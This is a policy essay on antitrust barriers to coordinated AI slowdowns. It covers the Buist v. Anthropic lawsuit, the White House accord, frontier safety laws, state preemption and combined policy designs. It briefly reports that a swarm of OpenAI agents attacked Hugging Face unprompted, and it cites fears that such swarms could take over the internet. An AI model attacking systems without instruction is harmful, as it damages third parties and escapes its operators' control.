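Neither guidance nor a business review letter would stop customers from suing. Guidance governs what the agencies choose to enforce. Courts may find it persuasive in private cases, but they don't have to follow it. The agencies can explain how they interpret an exemption Congress created, but they can't create one. A cautious company lawyer could therefore read encouraging guidance and still advise against a pause.

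### From an open letter to a lawsuit

Anthropic had raised the idea of a coordinated pause by June 2026. Its research institute wrote that the company expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so in a way that outsiders could verify. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

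Dario Amodei made a more specific proposal on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because that summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face without being told to. He worried that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within six to twelve months. He thought an extra year or two of work on making AI behave as intended could greatly reduce the danger.

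His plan had three steps:

- Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

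The second step creates the antitrust problem, and Amodei acknowledged that some forms of that step would need government support. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that he asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". A waiver for conversations might not cover an agreement to limit progress, so he may have asked for less protection than his plan needs.

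Elon Musk shared the essay about an hour later with the comment "Dario is right", according to Legal 500. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed that day. Two days later Altman said OpenAI didn't intend to wait for an exemption or a new law. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

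On 18 September four subscribers filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in a federal court in California. They are suing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, and want to represent everyone in the country who pays for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok. They claim that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly and so made subscriptions less valuable. They want treble damages and a court order.

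Almost all the plaintiffs' evidence is public. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, found no internal documents or confidential witnesses in the complaint. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer, his rivals' replies as acceptance, and his request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew they were coordinating. If that last argument succeeds, a developer that publicly asks whether a safety plan is legal will supply evidence against itself.

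The plaintiffs object to competitors who "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake, and their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warns that AI could kill everyone if profit-making companies control safety through private agreements. They accept that each company may choose to slow down on its own, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they don't object to companies asking the government for regulation. The Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying since 1961, so the July letter, which employees addressed to the government, is probably weak evidence.

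The plaintiffs may struggle to prove that an agreement exists. An executive who says that a rival is right about slowing down hasn't promised to do so, and Musk's three words didn't commit SpaceXAI to any particular speed. Lehane's statement helps the plaintiffs more because it confirms weeks of joint work. But the companies might have spent those weeks on shared tests or threat reports, which are probably lawful.

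The harm to customers is also hard to measure. In Gan's model, customers get 45% of computing power when three developers race, and 87.3% under a common rule that delays AI by at most 12 months. Under the rule, they would have more capacity to use existing models but would wait longer for better ones. Gan's figures can't show which effect matters more to customers.

The case was still in its early stages in November. Koenig (2026), in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*, reported that SpaceXAI had tried to separate itself from the other defendants and move its dispute to arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed. On 16 November, Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, reported that the judge had refused to separate SpaceXAI from the other defendants. That decision doesn't settle whether the companies broke the law.

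The same four companies and Meta also face a lawsuit with the opposite aim. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* reports that Public Citizen and three other non-profits asked a California state court in November to stop the companies from developing or releasing new models. The non-profits rely on the state's unfair competition law and argue that the companies endanger the public. A court order would be legally safer than a private pact because companies that obey a judge aren't conspiring with one another.

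### What the White House accord leaves out

In mid-September President Trump called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). On 29 September he nevertheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Musk's company (formerly xAI) and the chipmaker Nvidia.

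Gan describes four layers of safety checks in the accord. Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, set up an internal team to make sure the controls work, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties, and doesn't require companies to publish their audit results. It also doesn't limit how fast they develop AI.

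The accord doesn't slow the race in Gan's model because each company still chooses its own speed. Safety checks could reduce the danger at any given speed, but developers would respond by going faster. For example, if safety research became 25% more productive, the chance of catastrophe at the original speed would fall from 75% to 63%. Developers would then raise their research share from 50% to 61%, which would bring the chance back up to 66%, undoing about a quarter of the improvement.

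Writing the four layers into law would make the checks compulsory, but each company would still choose its own speed. The model also doesn't cover the audits themselves. An auditor who found a dangerous AI system and persuaded its developer to withdraw it could prevent a disaster without changing the pace of the industry.

A voluntary promise to slow down wouldn't hold in the model either, because each company would gain by speeding up again. Holding the companies to their promises would require monitoring and penalties, which would also make the agreement easier to challenge in court.

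Even the accord's modest cooperation carries some legal risk. Gan cites a warning from the law firm Crowell & Moring that the regular meetings may raise antitrust concerns. Legal 500 notes that the government gave the companies no immunity when it brought them together, although customers were already suing them, accusing them of coordination. Official encouragement alone is a weak defence. In 1940 the Supreme Court rejected oil companies' defence that federal officials had known of their scheme to support prices and tacitly approved it.

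### The case for a safe harbour

Supporters of legal protection argue that uncertainty discourages cooperation even if developers would win in court. A company considering a safety project has to allow for years of litigation, treble damages and further suits from customers and states. It could easily decide that the risk isn't worth taking for a project that may bring in no revenue. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter cooperation even when it is demonstrably beneficial. The Buist suit supports this argument, because customers sued within a week over public statements.

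Felstead wants a safe harbour, which protects conduct that meets set conditions, rather than a general exemption for the industry. He suggests that Congress could amend federal law to extend the 2015 exemption for information about cyber threats to information about the risks of frontier models. Congress could also amend the cooperative research act to permit limits on output if they demonstrably reduce a particular risk, such as a newly discovered dangerous capability. Developers would have to use a transparent process with a time limit and outside review.

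Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* on 17 September that some senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill earlier in the year. The effort is associated with Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat from California. Congress hadn't enacted an exemption when the Buist plaintiffs filed their complaint on 18 September. Quick action looked unlikely because the House was about to leave Washington until after the midterm elections and its speaker, Mike Johnson, had said that AI legislation couldn't be rushed.

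The companies may have wanted more than Felstead or Amodei proposed. Koenig (2026) reported in October, in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. A waiver for sharing test results would give them little chance to harm customers, but a broad exemption could also protect agreements about which products to sell and when.

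### The case against a special exemption

Competition officials from both parties oppose an exemption. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," Ferguson said in September, meaning that the leading companies might use both to keep challengers out. An exemption alone might not keep them out, because a newcomer outside the agreement could keep working and catch up. But if the leading companies agreed on how fast to develop AI and the government then imposed that limit on everyone, the newcomer would have to follow a rule its larger rivals had written.

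Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He meant that a careful company shouldn't lose out to a careless one, but a competition lawyer could read a promise that nobody will lose ground as a cartel agreement. Lawmakers and some smaller technology companies also fear that an antitrust waiver would strengthen the largest firms, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

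Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, argues that existing law already deals with dangerous and defective products and that "there's no AI exemption from laws already on the books". Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under Biden, says that companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products, and that legitimate collaboration on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Álvaro Bedoya, a former FTC commissioner, also sees no need for an exemption.

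In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao of the Open Markets Institute call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. However, they propose a way to structure safety talks until the government takes the lead.

These arguments are strong for information sharing and common tests. If the law already permits them, an exemption adds little except a chance for abuse, and clear guidance could reassure most developers. But Kanter's assurance doesn't cover a joint slowdown. Mondaq reports that he distinguishes sharing information about threats from an exemption that might protect cartel-like conduct. Developers would still have no lawful way to agree privately on a common limit to the pace of development, which some people think is the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

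Felstead's narrow amendment would allow a temporary pause after a specific danger appeared, but not the continuous limit on research that produces the large reductions in Gan's model. Felstead considers a law that obliges developers to stop at set thresholds the cleanest solution, though the least likely in the near term. Such a law would also be consistent with the Supreme Court's reasoning in the engineers' case, because Congress would be deciding when competition is too dangerous. Amodei turned to legislation in November.

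Developers might slow down without any agreement if each could see what the others were doing, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Evaluators inside every company could provide that information by publishing their findings. A developer that read the reports and decided alone to wait would be acting lawfully. If the companies instead exchanged the reports privately and then slowed down together, a court could treat the exchange as evidence of a secret agreement.

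## Whether frontier safety rules weaken competition and state protections

Legislation avoids the antitrust problem, but it can harm people today in other ways. Testing, reporting and licensing may cost so much that only large companies can afford them, which would shield the leading developers from new competitors. Congress may also agree to regulate frontier models only in exchange for overriding state laws on chatbots, hiring software, deepfakes and consumer protection.

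### Who has to comply

A safety audit costs much the same whether a developer has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Suppose a developer spends $10 million a year on audits, tests and reports. That is 50% of revenue for a start-up earning $20 million a year, 2% for a company earning $500 million, and less than 0.02% for Anthropic, whose reported annualized revenue is $65 billion. A licensing requirement can hurt a newcomer even more, because the newcomer has nothing to sell until it gets a licence, while established rivals can keep selling their existing models.

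Exempting small companies can also leave victims to bear the losses first. LawAI points out that this happens when the law acts only after harm occurs, whereas developers pay for prevention upfront and usually pass the cost on to customers. Some victims can't afford a lawyer to seek compensation.

Legislators use thresholds to try to spare small firms. Some thresholds are based on the number of operations used to train a model, and others on the developer's revenue or spending.

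| Law or proposal | Who must comply | Main duties | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a report with each new model and report critical incidents; large developers also publish a safety framework | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, with the same revenue threshold after amendment | Much the same as SB 53, with incident reports due within 72 hours | Signed in December 2025; due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
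| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | All providers; heavier duties normally start above 10²⁵ operations | Document the model and summarise its training data; the strongest models also need risk evaluations, incident reports and security | Duties since 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (US House bill) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, in three tiers by revenue and spending | Reports for all; yearly audits for large developers; continuous outside assessment for very large ones | Not passed; its Democratic sponsor is rewriting it |
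| Anthropic's June 2026 proposal | Over 10²⁵ operations, plus either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion a year in AI research | Outside testing, risk reports every six months, incident reports within 15 days | Proposal only |

California's heavier duties apply to very few firms. Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* counts about five to eight, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators responded to the bill's opponents by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and dropping independent audits that would have started in 2030. The higher threshold spared mid-sized companies, but dropping the audits also relieved the largest ones of what might have been their most demanding duty.

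LawAI thinks the California and New York laws are becoming a de facto national standard. California makes developers publish their reports, while the EU has them disclose similar information directly to regulators, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Publication helps outside researchers and smaller rivals learn from leading developers, although a company will probably disclose less in a public report.

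Thresholds based on training compute go out of date. As chips get cheaper, ordinary start-ups will be able to afford to train models with 10²⁶ operations, and as methods improve, dangerous models will need fewer operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, add that a system's abilities increasingly depend on the software around the model and on the computing power used to run it. They propose regulating large developers as companies, much as American law regulates banks and insurers.

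A revenue threshold has a different gap, because a laboratory could spend billions on a powerful model before it sells anything. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a proposal from Anthropic that would cover such a laboratory because of its research spending. The FRONTIER Act wouldn't impose its heavier duties on that laboratory. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a "large" developer must have both $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending, and a "very large" one must have $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending. The bill would let a Commerce Department official raise these thresholds, but the summary mentions no power to lower them.

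The evidence on compliance costs is poor. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster AI adoption, and the figure rests on the group's own assumptions. The estimate covers all kinds of state AI laws, so it can't show whether a frontier audit would ruin a start-up.

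### Amodei's five principles

Dario Amodei published a plan for much stronger federal rules on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants development to slow down enough to be safe. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out his five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

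1. **Risk assessment.** Developers assess a model's risks before they start training it and before their own staff use it, as well as before release. They disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** A government agency, or a private body it has authorised, tests the models. Officials can block training, internal use or release if the risk to society is unacceptable.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Independent evaluators work inside each company, as in his September plan.
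4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A developer waits 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. The regulator can extend the wait.
5. **Pacing.** Officials can stop the training or use of a model that reaches a set level of capability without matching safeguards.

These powers go well beyond those in the FRONTIER Act. Under that bill, the Commerce Department could suspend a model only if it posed an imminent risk of a disaster, meaning at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. A final order would lapse after 90 days unless officials made a new finding. Amodei's pacing rule would let officials act when safeguards fell behind, even if no disaster was imminent.

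The waiting period might slow AI less than it seems to. In Gan's model, a delay of about a year lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 47%. Four 90-day waits would add up to about that long, but developers could continue other research during each wait, so the real delay would be shorter. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Andrew Yoon of the safety non-profit CivAI as saying that nothing in the plan would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically.

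Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a milder version of the plan. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), the company postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January and will try a 14-day wait, far shorter than the one Amodei wants the law to require.

### The charge of regulatory capture

In September, David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of seeking regulatory capture. In a statement reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he argues that the two companies have a duopoly at the frontier and can slow down whenever they like. He says lawsuits and customers already punish unreliable models, and he sees no need for evaluators to police competitors "who aren't even at the frontier".

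Townhall's opinion article *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) adds the argument about fixed costs. It cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and approved no new trunk carrier in 40 years. It also questions the independence of METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, because some of Anthropic's investors fund AI safety groups.

Amodei's supporters can reply that rules for the strongest models mainly burden the companies that build them. A start-up that sells a dental booking assistant built on someone else's model would have no duties under SB 53 or Amodei's plan. The waiting period could even help challengers if it applied only to models that advanced the frontier, because the leader would have to wait while a rival a few months behind caught up. Whether it worked this way would depend on how Congress defined a "much more capable" model.

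The article's example also weakens the argument about cost. It names Meta as the competitor most exposed to these rules, but reports that Meta made a profit of over $60 billion last year. Meta can afford auditors, but has more to fear from limits on releasing its models' weights. The article also criticizes Amodei's September essay for ignoring product liability. His November plan keeps existing liability, and complying with the new rules would not by itself let a company escape it.

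Compliance costs would also be a minor obstacle for a newcomer competing at the frontier. If it was spending $1 billion on AI, $10 million for compliance would add 1%. An official who can delay its first model is a bigger threat. The airline board kept newcomers out by refusing them permission to fly, not through audits. That precedent is a reason to worry about powers to block a model, especially if the evaluators have ties to established companies, but much less about published safety reports.

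Companies can also capture regulation by keeping it weak. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project fear that Amodei's plan would let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk reports but doubts that anyone can write a requirement that a determined company couldn't game. He says Anthropic already has one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 and another that it actually follows.

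Charlie Bullock of LawAI agrees with much of Amodei's essay but distrusts Anthropic's lobbying. According to Common Dreams, he says the only federal bill its lobbyists have promoted was an industry draft from October. It would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block a model only if catastrophic harm was imminent. To test the company, Bullock proposes writing the strong bill that Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

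Other evidence could help distinguish an honest safety rule from a barrier to competition:

- If developers kept stopping their training runs just below 10²⁶ operations, or avoided growing past $500 million in revenue, the duties above those levels would be a serious burden.
- If newcomers waited longer than established companies for approval of similar models, the regulator would be protecting the leaders. If it regularly blocked the leaders' models, the charge of capture would be much weaker.
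- Audit bills from companies of different sizes would show whether fixed costs matter. The FRONTIER Act would help here, because Congress's auditors would have to report every year on the market for evaluators and on their independence from the industry.

SB 53 has been in force for only 11 months and places its heavier duties on a few firms, so it can't yet provide much of this evidence. Its drafting counts against the simplest version of the charge, that companies are using such rules to burden small rivals. Those companies would want a low revenue threshold, but California raised the threshold during drafting.

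### State laws as a bargaining chip

States have written most of the American rules on present AI harms. The National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* lists laws against explicit deepfakes, deception of voters, spam calls and software that sets rents, and laws that require companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI. Most of the 20 states with comprehensive privacy laws let people opt out of high-risk automated decisions.

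Companies that operate nationwide would rather follow one set of rules, and people who fear a catastrophe want federal power over frontier models. That makes a deal possible in which the industry accepts frontier rules on risks such as bioweapons and rogue AI, and Congress preempts state laws on other subjects. Job applicants and deepfake victims could lose state protections as a result.

In May 2025 House Republicans made the earliest attempt to block state AI regulation, proposing a ten-year ban in a budget bill and offering nothing in return. The Open Markets Institute condemned it in *Open Markets Lambasts House Committee’s Blank Check to Silicon Valley Oligarchs*, and attorneys general from 40 states and territories signed a letter against it, according to the Washington State Attorney General. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reports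 that Amodei also opposed it and asked for a national transparency standard instead. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

Republicans then tried to put a similar ban in the annual defence bill. Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025) reported the attempt that November, but Congress left the ban out. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and denied some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws were "onerous". An executive order can't repeal a state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that no court had ruled on the Justice Department's theory by late November.

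*Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) describes a White House framework from March 2026 that combined protections for children and creators with sweeping preemption of state law. In February, the White House had told Utah legislators that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican bill on frontier AI, which later died in the state senate. According to Transformer's *The White House's risky war on the Utah AI bill*, the bill mostly copied SB 53 but also required large developers to publish plans to protect children. It would therefore have addressed both present harms and existential risk.

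The clearest proposal to trade state powers for frontier rules was the Great American AI Act, a draft bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released on 4 June. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that large developers would have had to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. In return, states would have lost the power for three years to regulate how companies develop models. They could still have regulated how people use AI, and general laws, such as those on civil rights, would have remained in force.

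*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that industry groups including the Business Software Alliance supported the draft, while Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO labour federation were among the groups that objected to preemption. More than 130 organisations signed Check My Ads' letter against the draft, *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*. They included anti-monopoly groups such as the Open Markets Institute and the American Economic Liberties Project, as well as the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on advanced AI risks. Some members of the two camps of 2023 therefore agree, at least on preemption.

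The letter argues that nobody can separate development from use. If a state bans chatbots from helping with bioweapons, or lending programs from discriminating by race, the company has to change how it trains the model. It could then sue, claiming that the state is regulating development. Even if the state would win, its attorney general might not have the money for years of litigation. This argument is strongest for rules about a model's behaviour and weaker for a law that makes employers tell applicants about their screening software, because an employer can comply with that law without changing the model.

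### From a ceiling to a floor

The FRONTIER Act, which the same two representatives introduced on 23 July, would override much less state law. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. The bill expressly keeps general laws, rules for companies that use AI, and protections for minors. Most state laws on hiring and deepfakes should therefore survive, and the bill would mainly override the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois.

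That exchange has advantages for someone worried about existential risk, because the federal bill includes the audits that California dropped and allows emergency orders to suspend a model. But a state couldn't add transparency, audit or reporting duties later if AI advanced faster than Congress could amend its law.

In September, a coalition of 26 attorneys general rejected the idea that people should give up state protection to get federal protection. Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026) reports that they asked Congress for federal safety testing, international cooperation to pace AI, and a prohibition on preempting state law. Their letter cited OpenAI's own call for mandatory national regulation, according to Infobae's *Una coalición de fiscales estatales de EEUU pide al Congreso una regulación*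 (2026).

State officials are also using existing laws against new dangers. In November, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face under laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that at least eight other states were already suing over harm that ChatGPT allegedly did to children and other users. A broad preemption clause that weakened general consumer law could therefore hinder action on both present harm and loss of control.

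On 19 November Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place. If federal law gave a developer 15 days to report an incident and a state gave it three, the state's deadline would stand, whereas a federal ceiling would override it. Amodei also wants federal law to be primarily a floor. Someone would still have to decide which law is stricter, even when the two protect people in different ways, such as when a state requires a short public report and a federal agency requires a long confidential one.

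The November elections gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says that Trahan may proceed without Obernolte, who hasn't accepted the changes. As of 4 December, lawmakers still hadn't agreed on whether federal rules should override state ones (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026).

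People who want frontier rules disagree about which subjects to leave to the states. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, who wrote the Utah bill, would give catastrophic risk to the federal government and leave child safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states. Mowshowitz could accept federal preemption on deepfakes, content labels and child safety, but wants states to remain free to regulate frontier models.

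CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, told the same panel that conflicting state rules are especially expensive for small businesses. That is a reasonable argument for uniform rules on hiring software or chatbots, which thousands of small companies sell or use, although these are the state protections that consumer groups most want to keep. It gives little reason to override frontier laws, because their main duties fall on a few companies with large legal departments.

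Like frontier safety rules, a federal law addressing one present harm could weaken state protections against another. Mondaq's *Bipartisan Coalition Of State Attorneys General Opposes House Children’s Online Safety Bill* reports that 44 attorneys general opposed a House bill on children's safety because it would broadly preempt state consumer protection and privacy laws.

### Postponed duties in Europe and Colorado

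The EU put frontier duties first without such a bargain. Under the AI Act's original timetable, rules for general-purpose models applied from August 2025, and rules for high-risk uses such as hiring were to follow in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules because the technical standards companies needed weren't ready. In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to delay the rules for uses such as hiring until 2 December 2027.

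European job applicants therefore wait 16 months longer for these protections, although existing discrimination and data protection law still protects them. The high-risk rules cover many businesses and products, while the strictest model rules cover a few developers. This makes the high-risk rules harder to put into practice and gives more companies a reason to resist them, so the delay doesn't prove that European politicians care more about extinction than about discrimination.

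Something similar happened in Colorado. Its 2024 AI Act required developers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, but legislators delayed it until June 2026. Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued over the law, and in May the governor signed a replacement that relies mainly on notifying people. The privacy group EPIC says it removes "many important safety and testing requirements". California's SB 53 had taken effect only four months earlier. Illinois, however, has passed both a frontier law and, as LawAI notes, a law against discriminatory AI in hiring.

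## Policies that serve both aims

In Europe, the rules for frontier AI took effect on time, but the rules protecting job applicants are not yet in effect. Policymakers can sometimes avoid this kind of trade-off by choosing a policy that reduces both present harms and existential risk, or by pairing two policies so that one makes up for the other's main drawback. Nobody has yet tried most of these designs on frontier AI, so the evidence for them comes mainly from economic models and other industries.

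### A speed limit that keeps the competitors

A government that wants slower development doesn't have to reduce the number of developers. It could cap the share of computing power that each frontier developer spends on capability research, which would leave more for customers. Gan's figures suggest that even a loose cap would help about as much as a merger:

| Policy | Probability of catastrophe | Takeoff period | Computing power left for customers |
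|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers, no limit | 75% | 18 months | 45% |
| Two developers after a merger, no limit | 53% | 27.7 months | 84% |
| Three developers, research capped at 10% | 52% | about 28 months | 85% |
| Three developers, research capped at 5% | 40% | about 33 months | 90% |
| Only one of three keeps to 10% | 68% | – | 85% at one, 49% at the others |

The months for the two caps follow from Gan's formula for arrival dates. People worried about market power keep three suppliers but wait longer for better models. People worried about extinction get a large reduction in risk, but a much smaller one than under the strictest common rule, which lowers the risk to 6%.

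A cap on the percentage of chips a developer can use for research favours the largest developer, because a company with ten times as many chips can do ten times as much research within the same limit. Capping the total amount of research each developer can do would let smaller developers catch up, but it would also shrink the lead that gives a front-runner time to pause.

Inspectors would also have to tell research use from customer use, which is difficult when a company's own engineers use the same models as its customers. Gan notes that a developer improves its odds of winning by secretly speeding up, even if everyone else obeys. A national cap also doesn't bind foreign developers.

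### Safety talks under government supervision

Regulators can't set a sensible limit on the speed of AI development without knowing what developers have found, and developers need to warn one another about dangers. But antitrust law makes it risky for developers to discuss speed privately. One option is for developers to share evidence under official supervision while the government alone decides how fast they may go.

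Mondaq advises companies to define any collaboration narrowly, limit exchanges of commercially sensitive information, keep making their own decisions and check whether they are excluding anyone. A supervising official could enforce these limits by setting the agenda, attending the meetings and publishing a record. Developers could then discuss a new attack method or a failed test, but not prices or launch dates.

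Competition authorities would keep the ban on private pacts, and safety researchers would get earlier warnings. Even opponents of an antitrust exemption, such as Hanley and Rao, want structured safety talks, so agreement may be possible. But official supervision wouldn't remove every legal risk. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* (2026) warns that companies that agree to slow down must also consider trade secrets, export controls and their duties to shareholders.

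The talks could fail if the largest companies write the tests. The White House accord leaves safety standards to its signatories, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord sets up no common auditor and specifies no single testing method. If the signatories decide these things themselves, they may choose tests that suit their own products. Giving smaller developers and consumer groups seats at the meetings would make it harder for them to do so.

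### Slower training with equal access

Limits on frontier training could leave a few developers with little threat from new rivals. A government could therefore combine the limits with a duty to serve business customers on equal terms. A developer would have to publish its prices and conditions, give customers notice before cutting them off, and offer a company that sells legal software the same model at the same price it charges its own legal product. The regulator would have to monitor both access fees and usage fees.

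Anti-monopoly groups would gain protection for the many businesses that build on frontier models, but would accept that few companies can train one. Safety advocates would give up little, except where equal access conflicts with security. This happened in June 2026, when the Commerce Department let Anthropic supply its Mythos 5 model to a group of "trusted partners", and OpenAI said that only a few government-approved organisations would get its newest model. Persuasion's *We Need An AI Regulator* (2026) complains that nobody knows who has final authority over such decisions or what the decisions are based on.

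An equal-access policy could restrict a dangerous model to customers who meet published criteria, with a deadline for each decision and a right of appeal. A small water company with adequate security would then have the same claim as a large bank. However, a developer could cite security to refuse a customer that competes with it, and only a regulator with good technical staff could tell whether the reason was genuine.

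### Sharing the prize

Governments can also make winning the race less valuable. Under a windfall clause, an AI company promises in advance to share part of any extraordinarily large profits. The idea began as a way to distribute AI's benefits more fairly, but *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) finds that it could also make development safer. In theory, when no developer clearly leads, a suitable clause can often make all of them fully safe and raise their expected payoffs. The developers gain most from joining when the race is most dangerous. This fits Gan's finding that racing developers slow down when the prize is a smaller share of what they have at stake.

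The main weakness of a voluntary promise to share future profits is that a developer has less reason to make one once it has a clear lead and expects to win. Rivals who agreed privately to pool future profits could also face antitrust trouble. A tax on exceptional profits would avoid both problems because it doesn't need the leader's consent, but legislators would have to pass it over the objections of very rich companies.

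*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes spreading the gains from AGI through share ownership. Companies would develop AGI within a framework set by government, with stronger corporate governance and shareholders from many countries. Profits would be shared more widely than control, since small shareholders rarely decide what a company does. People who can't afford shares would get nothing from the arrangement, and investors who want quick returns might push companies to develop AGI faster.

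### A cautious public developer

A government could build advanced AI itself and put safety before speed. In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, such a project improves welfare "in some environments". According to UChicago Harris, the public project offers a safer route to the technology, and its caution encourages private developers to be more careful too. Switzerland is pursuing a similar approach.

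The second benefit depends on rivals taking the project seriously. In Gan's version of the contest, a developer's odds against a rival shrink by about 7% for every month it falls behind. If a public developer took 69 months, the pace of the strictest common rule, while private ones took 18, it would have about a 2% chance of beating any given one of them to commercial leadership. The private developers could then almost ignore it. There may therefore be no pace at which a public developer is slow enough to be safe but still fast enough for rivals to take it seriously.

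A public developer could reduce present harms even if it never reached the frontier. Hospitals and universities could use its models without depending on a handful of companies, and researchers could study how it tested those models. Anti-monopoly groups would gain an alternative supplier, and safety advocates would gain a place to try methods that companies think are too expensive.

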